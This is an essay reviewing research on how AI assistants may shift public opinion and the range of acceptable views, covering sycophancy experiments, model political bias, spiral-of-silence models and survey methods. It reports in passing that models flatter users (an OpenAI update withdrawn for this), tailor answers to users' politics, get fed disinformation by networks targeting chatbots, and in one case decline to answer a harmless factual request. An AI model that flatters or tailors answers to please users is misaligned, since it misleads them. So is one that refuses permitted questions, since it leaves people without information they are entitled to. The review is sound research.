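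The first two experiments also included a chatbot with no special instructions, which is the best guide to ordinary use. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that these standard models had no effect on political attitudes. Rathje's results show the effects a more flattering assistant could have, without establishing that current assistants have them.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test of whether sycophantic advice drives people apart. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others decided after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. The chatbot was sycophantic, as 62%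 of the considerations it raised favoured the option the person was already leaning towards.

Even so, it brought people closer together. Compared with those who decided alone, people who had leaned towards a higher choice went 0.113 standard deviations lower, and people who had leaned towards a lower one went 0.103 higher. The gap between the two groups therefore changed by

−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 standard deviations.

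The gap was about 1.03 without the chatbot, so it was roughly a fifth smaller with it. That reduction is close to the weight in Burn-Murdoch's formula. The two movements were almost equal, so the average would have changed little. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

People's choices probably converged because they had missed some considerations, and even a flattering chatbot mentioned enough of them to influence those choices. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the chatbot made smaller errors. When Conlon and Schwardmann told it to be more sycophantic, the convergence disappeared, but users' choices were still no further apart than those of people who had decided alone.

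Participants also guessed how other people had chosen, and earned a bonus if one guess was accurate. The conversations brought the two groups' guesses closer together by 0.11 standard deviations. This is rare evidence that an ordinary chatbot can affect a descriptive norm, though participants may have assumed that others thought as they now did. The guesses were also about strangers' choices in an experiment, which carry no social penalty.

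These results may not carry over to politics, since few people have party loyalties about how to split three dollars. In Hewitt's experiment, where people discussed real political proposals with ordinary models, the gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. Advice doesn't always correct mistakes either. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, and an unmodified model hindered them about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. The best current estimate is that ordinary assistants draw people together on practical choices but have little effect on the distance between partisans.

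Whether this lasts depends on what companies build next. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery, and their participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Rathje's participants preferred an agreeable chatbot, but the alternative was one that challenged them. People may like roughly the amount of agreement they get now, which would give companies little reason to change it. Advertising had only just reached ChatGPT when Conlon and Schwardmann ran their experiment, so Brady and Finkel's prediction remains untested.

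### A different assistant for each party

Opinions could also move apart if people with different politics chose different assistants. If conservatives all used one model and liberals all used another, views within each group might become more alike while the two groups grew further apart.

Models differ politically in ways that match where they come from. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. Western models gave more favourable descriptions of people associated with human rights and inclusion. Chinese models were more favourable to people associated with state stability and less favourable to Chinese dissidents. Among the American models, Gemini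 favoured progressive values and Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism. De Bie concludes that anyone who picks a model also picks an ideological perspective.

People in one country who use different assistants may still be drawn towards similar opinions, because Röttger and colleagues found that models from different developers took much the same side on most issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which compared six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election, also found considerable overlap. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had fairly similar profiles, while GPT was more neutral and Grok differed on several proposals about migration, crime and gender. The chatbots' texts tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. Only Grok was as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's party, as to the Social Democrats. If Chinese users rely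 on Chinese models and Europeans on Western ones, opinion could converge within countries while diverging between them.

There is some evidence that Republicans and Democrats turn to different assistants. On X, users can ask Grok or Perplexity, an AI search company's chatbot, to check a post. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analysed about 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. But people who request fact-checks in public are not typical users, and this sorting does little harm if both chatbots give the same verdict.

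Most people have not sorted themselves into different assistants by politics. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 8% Grok. Supporters of both parties therefore presumably use many of the same assistants. This could change, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates how models might then diverge as companies train them on their own users' reactions.

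A single assistant can also give different people different answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) put typically Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked it eight questions about other subjects. Its answers varied with the politics those opinions suggested, much as in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit. Two ChatGPT users may therefore get less similar advice than the market shares imply.

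AI assistants may neither draw opinions together nor drive them apart. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a case similar to Felix Simon's and predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits.

### Chatbots built to moderate

Several experiments show that a chatbot can make people's opinions more moderate when someone designs it to. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel asked 1,035 Americans for their opinions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy. A control group then chatted about firefighters, while the others discussed the subject on which their opinion was most extreme with GPT-4o-mini, which had instructions to argue against them. It argued bluntly with some people, and with others it acknowledged their view and asked questions.

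Across the two experiments, both the blunt and the attentive chatbot made people's positions less extreme, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the control group. In the first experiment alone, the groups did not differ significantly. The chatbot's manner had more effect on how people felt about their opponents. People who had talked to the attentive chatbot felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them, and were more willing to talk to them, than people who had talked to the blunt one.

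In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, asked 811 Americans to rate on a seven-point scale how much their country should support Ukraine. He then had GPT-4o try to move them to the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. He left out anyone who had started there. The chatbot reduced people's average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points more than a control chatbot did, and a significant effect remained a month later. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points. Most people in both groups did not change their answer.

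The control chatbot was deliberately sycophantic, with instructions to validate people and leave them more confident. The gap between the liberals and conservatives who used it did not widen, which is some evidence that flattery alone won't always polarise people.

These experiments don't show what ordinary assistants do. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot argued against each user's most extreme opinion, and Walter's was given each user's starting position and the position to move them toward. An ordinary assistant has no such target, and may present the user's own side more favorably than the opposing one. Participants also had little choice of subject. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter found that a plain list of arguments worked about as well as the chatbot, so the selection of arguments may matter more than the conversation.

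The midpoint is also an odd definition of moderation. "The current level of support" describes whatever the government is doing, so the same answer would mean a different policy if the government changed course. Walter defends the midpoint as a natural reference point, but acknowledges that agreement on the value of depolarisation disappears once someone names a specific position.

### The centre, the acceptable range and the experts

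Much of this dispute comes from treating three outcomes as one: more moderate attitudes, a narrower range of acceptable opinion and more influence for experts. Each can happen without the others, but Burn-Murdoch writes of "moderate and expert-aligned stances" together.

In a hypothetical village, half the residents want to ban cars from the high street and half want no restrictions. After a year of consulting assistants, most of them favour a weekend ban. Their attitudes have moved to the centre without any input from a traffic engineer, but they still listen politely to a neighbour who wants a complete ban. The compromise may suit everyone. It may also drive away Saturday shoppers while lorries still endanger children walking to school, in which case either of the original plans would have been better.

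Expert influence can move people to one end of a scale. Suppose most parents in some region give their babies honey for a cough. Honey can carry bacterial spores that cause botulism in infants, so doctors advise against giving any before a child's first birthday. If every assistant repeats this advice, nearly all the parents may stop. This convergence would correct a dangerous mistake that a compromise of half a spoonful would leave in place. People who reject the practice can still stay friends with a grandmother who defends it.

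People's opinions can also become more moderate while they accept a wider range of views. In Hruschka and Appel's experiment, an attentive chatbot made participants' positions less extreme and left them more willing to talk to opponents. If people outside the experiment reacted the same way, their opinions would become more similar and they would be more tolerant of views unlike their own.

A narrower range of opinion is the most worrying outcome because it can stop people from correcting a shared mistake. According to Hvylya, Williams accepts that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that language models might reduce the diversity of views in society. Hruschka and Appel warn against drawing both sides of every dispute towards the middle. When a minority is demanding equal rights, a chatbot that does this may persuade people that the case for denying those rights has merit.

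Suppose AI assistants had existed in the United States in 1960, when psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder and state laws banned gay sex. A woman who thinks there is nothing wrong with her gay brother asks an assistant whether he is ill. It answers that he is, as it does for everyone who asks. She doesn't believe it, but she now expects other people to think she is ignorant, so she keeps quiet. If thousands of others do the same, the range of opinions considered acceptable narrows even though nobody's attitude has changed.

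The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973, after researchers and activists had challenged the classification in public for years. If AI assistants had existed then and had presented the consensus as beyond dispute, they could have made these critics harder to find and easier to dismiss. But an assistant could also have reported what most psychiatrists believed and added that the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had published evidence against it in 1957. A user who doubted the classification would then have known that her opinion was unusual, but that a serious researcher had defended it.

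## Feedback loops between AI answers and what people say in public

The woman in 1960 who doubts that her gay brother is ill slightly changes what others hear by keeping her opinion to herself. Her neighbours don't learn that she disagrees with the psychiatrists, and neither does anyone who later collects writing from her time. Her view would look rarer in that collection than it was, and an assistant trained on it could give answers that discourage the next person who has doubts.

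The fifth premise is that what people say and write after consulting assistants affects the answers assistants give later. This could happen if people fall silent, AI-written text fills the web, companies adjust their models in response to users and critics, or interested parties publish material for assistants to find. Such a feedback loop could make a small change grow, but only if every step in the loop occurs.

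### The spiral of silence

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s that people fear isolation and therefore pay attention to which opinions are common. Those who feel outnumbered speak less. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, so more of its supporters fall silent. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) gives the example of Republicans who support childhood vaccines. They are a majority in their party, but when opponents of vaccines dominate what they see online, they expect conflict and take less part in discussions.

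In a 2018 meta-analysis, *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. Squaring this gives 0.01, so perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. Most people evidently speak up or keep quiet for other reasons, such as temperament or interest in the subject. The correlation was no weaker online than offline.

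The largest correlation, 0.34, was for conversations with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affect people directly. This is the dairy farmer's situation. She borrows machinery from a neighbour, so that neighbour's contempt would be harder for her to ignore than a stranger's.

Even a weak tendency to stay quiet when one's opinion seems unpopular could matter if it kept repeating, but most studies measure people only once. Matthes (2015), in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, surveyed the same people three times about unemployment. Changes in their perceptions of public opinion were associated with changes in how much they spoke, as the theory predicts, though a study of one topic can't show how general this is.

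In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) asked members of political communities on Reddit to imagine a post on a contentious topic where nobody had yet expressed their view, and to rate how likely they were to express it. Participants were likely to express their view about half the time when they thought most members agreed with them, compared with 27.9% of the time when they thought they were in the minority. The final analysis used 439 responses from only 58 people, and what people say they would post may differ from what they do post.

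Zhao and colleagues excluded any opinion that the participant thought did not belong in the community. The remaining views were ones participants considered acceptable there, but they were still reluctant to post them if they thought few others agreed. An opinion can therefore disappear from a discussion while still being considered acceptable. Participants were less reluctant to upvote a minority view, which they could do anonymously, than to post one. They were likely to upvote a minority view 65% of the time, compared with 83% for a majority view.

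### Pluralistic ignorance

If enough people keep quiet, those in the majority can think they are in the minority. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that in surveys across 125 countries, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people thought only 43% of others would.

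Silence is the usual explanation for pluralistic ignorance, but Gavrilets and colleagues built a mathematical model in which it can occur even if everyone speaks honestly. Each person can support a new norm in public (*x* = 1), support the old one (*x* = −1) or stay silent (*x* = 0). The person also has a private attitude *y* and a belief *ỹ* about the average attitude of others, both between −1 and 1. She picks the action with the highest value of

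*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*.

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm and *c* is the cost of taking a side, while silence always has a payoff of zero. The *k*₁ term rewards acting on one's own attitude, and the *k*₂ term rewards acting as others would want.

To use invented numbers, suppose the farmer moderately favours the methane tax (*y* = 0.5), supporting it brings no direct benefit, *c* is 0.1, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.5. Her choice then depends on how hostile she thinks other farmers are.

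| Her belief about others (*ỹ*) | Value of supporting the tax | Value of opposing it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.25 | Supports it |
| −0.6 | −0.15 | −0.05 | Stays silent |
| −0.9 | −0.30 | 0.10 | Opposes it in public |

After each round, people's attitudes move towards their own actions and towards what they see others do. Their beliefs about others move towards their own attitudes and towards what they see others do. People can't see that someone has changed her mind until she changes her behaviour, so beliefs about public opinion lag behind actual opinion. In the simulations, this gap rose to a peak and then shrank. It peaked sooner and higher in "loose" cultures, which tolerate deviance, and lasted longer in "tight" ones, which punish it.

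Pluralistic ignorance had vanished by the end of the longest simulations, but this is only partly reassuring. Attitudes in the model drift towards what people do in public, so a misperception of others' views can eventually become true. For example, the farmer who keeps opposing the tax at meetings may come to dislike it.

Gavrilets and colleagues assumed that people can see the true average of everyone's public behaviour. They deliberately left out the effects of having unrepresentative acquaintances, and of gatekeepers or algorithms that make some opinions more visible than others. An assistant could be such a gatekeeper, so their model doesn't show whether misperceptions would disappear if people learned about their society from assistants.

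Even if misperceiving public opinion keeps people quiet, correcting them may do little to make them speak up. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested such a correction as part of research with 3,653 adults in 11 countries. People in every country underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Giving them the real figures was largely ineffective. It may have made them slightly more willing to express their own view, by 0.05 standard deviations, but the range of plausible values included zero.

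In the Pittsburgh experiment, by contrast, news of an election result removed people's reluctance to donate publicly to an anti-immigration group. One likely difference is stigma, since donors in Pittsburgh had reason to worry about their neighbours' disapproval, whereas in many places few people lose friends for believing in climate change. Reassurance won't make people speak if fear isn't what keeps them quiet, so correcting misperceptions should help most with opinions that people hide. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, however.

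### A worked example

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows how a spiral could develop and what an assistant might do to it. Suppose 40% of people support a view, 60% oppose it and nobody changes their mind. Each person speaks with a probability equal to the share of the public that they think is on their side. Everyone then takes the mix of opinions they hear as the true mix. If *P* is the perceived share of supporters, the next perceived share is

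*P*′ = 0.4*P* / [0.4*P* + 0.6(1 − *P*)].

At the start, people perceive support correctly, so *P* is 0.4. Supporters who speak make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the population, while opponents who speak make up 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Supporters are therefore 0.16 / 0.52 = 30.8% of the voices. People now believe that support is 30.8%, so supporters speak less and opponents speak more, and the next figure is

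0.4 × 0.308 / (0.4 × 0.308 + 0.6 × 0.692) = 22.9%.

Now suppose half of each person's impression comes from public speech and the other half from an assistant that reports accurate polls. After one round, perceived support is 0.5 × 30.8 + 0.5 × 40 = 35.4%. It stops falling when

*P* = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4*P* / [0.4*P* + 0.6(1 − *P*)],

which gives about 32%. The last row of the table replaces the accurate assistant with one that exaggerates support and always reports 60%.

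| Source of people's impressions | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public speech only | 40% | 30.8% | 22.9% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Half speech, half accurate assistant | 40% | 35.4% | 33.4% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| Half speech, half assistant reporting 60% | 40% | 45.4% | 47.8% | 49.0% | 50% |

The accurate assistant stops the spiral but doesn't reverse it. Supporters still speak less than opponents and make up only about 24% of the voices after perceptions settle. The exaggerating assistant makes a minority of 40% look like half the population, but it also makes public debate representative, because two sides that each think they have half the public are equally likely to speak.

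The example greatly exaggerates how much people respond to perceived support. The Reddit figures give a gentler result. If people in the majority speak half the time and those in the minority 27.9% of the time, supporters make up

0.4 × 0.279 / (0.4 × 0.279 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 27%

of the voices. If being further outnumbered doesn't silence them any more, the figure stays there. Some people also speak however unpopular their view is, and others never discuss politics.

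The example also assumes that everyone hears everyone else, whereas people mostly hear their friends. Castillo and Cozzo (2025), in *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics*, put the spiral into networks in which people tend to befriend those who agree with them and the friends of their friends. In the simplest version of their model, both sides keep speaking only if, for each side, the share of a typical person's contacts who agree with her is greater than

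(1 + *ξ*) / 2,

where *ξ* is the cost of speaking. If the cost is 0.2, each side needs more than 60% of its own contacts to agree. A national minority can meet this condition if its members know each other. In the simulations, moderate clustering of friends helped the minority to keep speaking, but too much clustering entrenched the majority. A group that had fallen silent also tended to remain silent after the conditions that had silenced it improved. An assistant that began reporting accurate polls after a minority had gone quiet might therefore achieve less than one that had done so from the start.

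The worked example also assumes that private opinions never change, and people could already learn about public opinion from polls before assistants existed. The assumption that anyone gets half of their picture of public opinion from an assistant is particularly generous, given how few people use chatbots for news.

### From a silent user to the next answer

Silence can feed back through assistants only if their answers change what users believe about other people. Bolet and Foos found that broadcasts can change these beliefs, but there is little evidence on assistants. The best comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions, in which conversations with a chatbot brought two groups' guesses about other people 0.11 standard deviations closer together.

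The user must then say something different in public. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people used chatbots that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or presented both sides, and then talked with other people. The chatbots influenced the participants' opinions and how they communicated in the later conversations. The experiment is small, but it is one of the few that examine how using a chatbot affects a later conversation between people.

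Multiplying Conlon and Schwardmann's result by the average correlation in the meta-analysis gives a rough estimate of the combined effect of these two links. If an assistant changed someone's perception of others by 0.11 standard deviations, and the correlation of 0.10 were entirely causal, that person's willingness to speak would change by 0.011 standard deviations. Using the correlation for family, friends and neighbours instead gives 0.037. Both effects are tiny for one person, but millions of people moving in the same direction could still change the mix of opinions online.

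That mix is already distorted. On Reddit's main forum for American politics, 74.4% of shared links had a liberal slant, while 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal, according to Zhao and colleagues. Self-silencing may explain part of the difference, but liberals may also enjoy posting more. Either way, a model that learned about American opinion from this forum would overestimate the share of liberals.

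Language models seem to treat visible agreement as real agreement. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated group discussions between AI agents, 80% of which were instructed to oppose a policy privately. Many went along with it in the discussions anyway. When asked how many others were privately opposed, the dissenting agents gave an average estimate of 66% with GPT-4o-mini, 49% with GPT-4o and 42% with Kimi-K2.7. The estimates were lowest for the model whose agents conformed most. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents with different invented personalities rate a film one after another. An early majority tended to grow when each agent saw the average rating so far, but this trend didn't appear when the average was hidden.

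These agents were playing roles, and Zhong's team used small, older models. An assistant asked about public opinion can bypass the distorted record by searching for a poll, but it may not do so. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) collected more than 15,750 answers by asking five AI models about each of the 35 American Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November election. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers, while GPT and Gemini hardly ever did.

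Some of the models cited Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls. A betting price estimates a candidate's chance of winning, not the share of people who support her. A candidate with 53% support a week before the vote may have a 90% chance of winning, and a careless reader who sees the 90% could conclude that hardly anyone supports her opponent.

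### Text that people write with AI

AI-written text can create a feedback loop even if nobody stops voicing their opinions. In Jakesch's experiment, a biased assistant changed people's posts more than their opinions. If such posts go online, later models may learn from them, and assistants may find them in searches much sooner. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral researcher at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16% of the sources chatbots cited in answers about politics, health and the environment.

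People also pick up the way chatbots write. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed recordings of academic talks on YouTube. After ChatGPT's release, speakers began to use words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", noticeably more. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, but the change still shows that AI language can reach audiences who never consulted an assistant. It is weak evidence about opinions, because these words don't signal a position. Words such as "undocumented" and "illegal" would be more informative, because choosing between them often means taking a side.

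*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, is the best-known warning about training models on AI-written text. The researchers trained each generation of a model on text from the one before, and rare content disappeared first. Unpopular opinions are rare content, so they would be among the first to disappear. But other researchers later avoided the collapse by adding the generated text to the original human writing instead of replacing that writing. Companies still have the human writing and filter what they add, so a complete collapse looks unlikely, though a gradual loss of unusual opinions is harder to rule out.

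Andrew Peterson's *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025) describes how the public could lose knowledge even if AI models did not get worse. People in his simulation can learn from a full range of sources or more cheaply from an AI that provides only the middle of the range. When the AI was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when it had no price advantage. Collapse isn't inevitable, because people in the simulation can notice what they are missing and pay for the full range. Peterson assumed that AI leaves out the extremes, which would need to be tested on real assistants.

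Dustin Wright and colleagues tested this in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025). They had 27 models write about 155 topics connected with 12 countries, using 200 phrasings drawn from real conversations, and measured how many different factual claims the answers contained. Nearly all the models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search, and larger models produced a narrower range than smaller ones. But newer models tended to produce a wider range than older ones, and giving a model retrieved documents widened its range. These results support Peterson's assumption that AI offers a narrower selection, but not the idea that the selection must keep shrinking.

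*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, proposes a full feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and learn them again from what those users write, until models and users are stuck with the same beliefs, including false ones. The researchers reproduced this in simulations. They also analysed conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after OpenAI released new versions.

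That timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or different tasks. If thousands of programmers arrive in one week, conversations may become less varied without anyone changing their beliefs. Diversity of conversation also differs from diversity of political opinion. Qiu's evidence makes lock-in worth investigating, but it doesn't establish that assistants have already caused it.

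### Ratings, rules and complaints

Companies also change their assistants in response to what people say about them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so user approval can change the answers that everyone gets.

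Training on users' ratings need not move all answers in one political direction. If conservatives reward conservative answers and liberals reward liberal ones, the model may learn to detect each user's politics and answer to please them. When it can't tell who is asking, the majority's preferences could dominate. Readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study preferred models told to be neutral, which gives companies some commercial reason to resist both tendencies.

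Feedback could also arise more directly through OpenAI's rules. Under its Model Spec, models are supposed to divide their attention between perspectives partly according to how accepted each one is. If assistants made the case against a carbon tax seem disreputable, and fewer people defended it in public as a result, a model would then give that case less space, as the rule requires. The rule also takes evidence into account, so the effect should be weakest on factual questions and strongest on questions of value, where acceptance may be almost the only thing to measure.

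Political pressure can change an assistant much faster than training on new text can, because a company can edit the assistant's instructions, as xAI did with Grok. But only Grok had changed much in Brookings' test, so other companies have either responded more slowly or responded in ways the test didn't detect.

Complaints about sources can also quickly change which ones assistants cite. In September 2026, The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited one small website in 22% of its answers to an election question. After the Post told OpenAI, the figure fell to 4% when the Post tested again. A newspaper can get a company's attention in a way most individuals can't, so those best at being heard may have the most influence on what assistants treat as reliable.

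This forms a complete loop only if the changed answers alter public opinion and the altered opinion then leads to different ratings or complaints. The earlier simulation of political sorting shows how models could diverge in this way, but no one appears to have observed the full cycle among real users.

### Writing for chatbots

The website in the Post's test was the Ballot Brief. Ben Torres Ezrick, a technology worker, built it with teams of AI agents to collect information about candidates, and he intended it for chatbots as well as people. Duncan and Schaul report that the Post asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide for an address in each of about 3,100 counties. Microsoft's Copilot cited the Ballot Brief in 75% of its answers. The site had merged two Californian candidates named Robert Garcia into one. It also credited a senator with supporting a bill that had passed before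 he took office, and Copilot repeated that error.

Ezrick seems to have wanted to inform voters, but someone with a cause could use the same method. His success may also have been partly luck, since Ballotpedia, an established guide with a team of about 90, had been accidentally blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. When a reliable source is missing, a chatbot may use whatever other sources are available. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that errors in the chatbots' guides often came from sites that AI appeared to have helped produce.

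Others have a clearer political purpose. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT included them in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that a Moscow-based network called Pravda publishes large numbers of false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded that the network aimed more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade readers directly.

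This kind of publishing could affect what people think others believe, as well as what they accept as fact. One person can run a hundred sites that present a fringe position as common sense, which can make the position look popular to a program that searches the web. Readers who visit the sites might notice that they have the same layout and no comments, but readers who see only an assistant's summary with three links would be less likely to notice.

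However, assistants draw on different sources, which makes them harder to manipulate all at once. Miyazaki and Thompson found that most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. GPT took about a quarter of its citations from government websites and almost a fifth from candidates' own campaign sites, while more than half of Claude's citations were to news. But assistants that cite different sources can still express similar opinions. Different newspapers can report the same consensus, and the leading models take similar sides on most issues.

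AI answers can influence what is published when publishers see what assistants cite, as they are able to do, and produce more of it. Jacob Loukota, who founded another AI-assisted election site, told the Post that bots had cited it 1.7 million times, far more than its number of human visitors. He hadn't planned to attract bots, and thought they liked the site because it cites its sources. Propagandists can also learn that citing sources may attract bots. These investigations establish that published material reaches chatbots' answers, but they didn't measure whether readers believed it or whether it changed what they thought their neighbours would accept.

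### How assistants could widen the range

An assistant can also interrupt a spiral of silence. Someone who suspects that her religion's rules on divorce are unjust may know nobody she can safely discuss them with. She can ask an assistant for the best argument against those rules without anyone in her congregation knowing. In Gavrilets's model, the most promising way to change an unwanted norm in a tight culture is to make it safer to express a view, for example through anonymity. A private conversation lets her hear and rehearse the argument without social risk, but she would still face that risk if she repeated it at the dinner table.

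An assistant can also tell her how many people agree with her, which may be more than she thinks. Gavrilets and colleagues note that surveys in 60 countries found solid majorities for basic women's rights among people who assumed that others did not support them. The multi-country climate study suggests that seeing one such figure would have only a small effect, but it tested a single message. An assistant could report the figure whenever the subject came up, and could find one for her own country or age group.

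Models seem able to estimate, to some extent, how people misjudge each other. Powdthavee and Geiger had four models estimate what people in 125 countries believed about others' willingness to pay for climate action. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13. Claude was more accurate when it was also given the actual level of willingness. All four models were less accurate for poorer and less connected countries, where surveys are also scarcer. In a further test on American climate policies such as a carbon tax, Gemini gave no estimates, probably because of its safety filters. Such a refusal would leave a user's misperception uncorrected.

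Powdthavee and Geiger didn't test what the models would tell a user, so their study doesn't show whether a model that can predict a misperception would also correct it. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because it put bots into networks of people who could see each other's answers and reasons. Participants in networks with a bot were less likely to say they hadn't changed their minds, and more likely to say their peers' ratings and reasons had persuaded them. As the title indicates, their beliefs can become more accurate, but a bot with wrong information might have been equally persuasive.

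Accurate figures can discourage some people from speaking. Gavrilets and colleagues report that in countries where most people oppose affirmative action, the public tends to overestimate how many support it. If a supporter in one of these countries asked an assistant how many people there agreed with her, a truthful answer would be lower than she expected, and she might decide to say less.

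## How a change in the public's sense of what is reasonable could be detected

If the supporter of affirmative action decided to say less, a survey of only her own opinion would show no change. Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only participants' own opinions, so researchers need different questions to detect a change in what the public considers reasonable. They also need to separate the influence of assistants from everything else that affects opinion, and to recruit far more participants than most experiments do.

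### Five kinds of question

The sample questions below apply five methods to the dairy farmer's methane tax.

| Method | Sample question | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of support | Out of 100 farmers in your district, how many support a tax on methane from cattle? | Descriptive norm |
| Coordination game | A farmer speaks in favour of the tax at a cooperative meeting. How socially appropriate is that? You earn $5 if you choose the most common answer. | Injunctive norm |
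| List experiment | How many of these statements do you agree with? (Half the respondents see an extra statement supporting the tax.) | Personal attitude, with some protection from disapproval |
| Willingness to speak | If the tax came up at the meeting, how likely would you be to give your opinion? | Expected behaviour |
| Direct rating | Could a reasonable person support the tax? | The respondent's own standard of what is acceptable |

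People's estimates of how many others support an opinion are the easiest to check, because researchers can compare them with a poll. The global climate survey that Powdthavee and Geiger used collected both these estimates and respondents' own opinions.

But a wrong estimate doesn't always reflect a wrong belief. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to answer closer to the middle of the scale, which inflates small groups and shrinks large ones. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, explain Americans' exaggerated estimates in this way. A simple version of the idea is

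answer = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × 50,

where *w* is higher for people who feel surer. If the farmer thinks 10% of her neighbours support the tax and *w* is 0.7, she will answer 22%. If a conversation with an assistant makes her surer of the same 10%, and *w* rises to 0.9, she will answer 14%. Her answer has fallen by eight points, although she thinks the same about her neighbours as before.

Respondents' estimates of what others think also lean towards their own opinions, so researchers need to ask for those opinions too. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, by Mildenberger and Tingley, found this pattern in the United States and China.

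### Paying people to match each other

The coordination game is a more direct measure of what a group considers appropriate. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber had 199 people read about someone choosing between several actions. In a practice example, someone who had found a wallet in a coffee shop could keep it, leave it, ask around or give it to the manager. Participants rated each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned an extra $5 or $10 if one of their ratings, chosen at random, matched the most common rating in their session. The payment encouraged them to report what they expected others to say instead of their own view. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because participants might have chosen it only as an easy way to match one another.

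They scored the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged them to get a norm *N* for each action. In one scenario, a person had $10 and could give some of it to a stranger. In another, both people had $5 and one could take money from the other. A $6 to $4 split in the person's favor scored 0.14 if they had given away $4, but −0.09 if they had taken $1. The ratings also helped predict what a separate group did with real money.

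Researchers could use the same game for opinions by having people rate someone who voices each possible position on a policy. The range of acceptable opinion would then be

*R* = {positions *x* for which *N*(*x*) > 0}.

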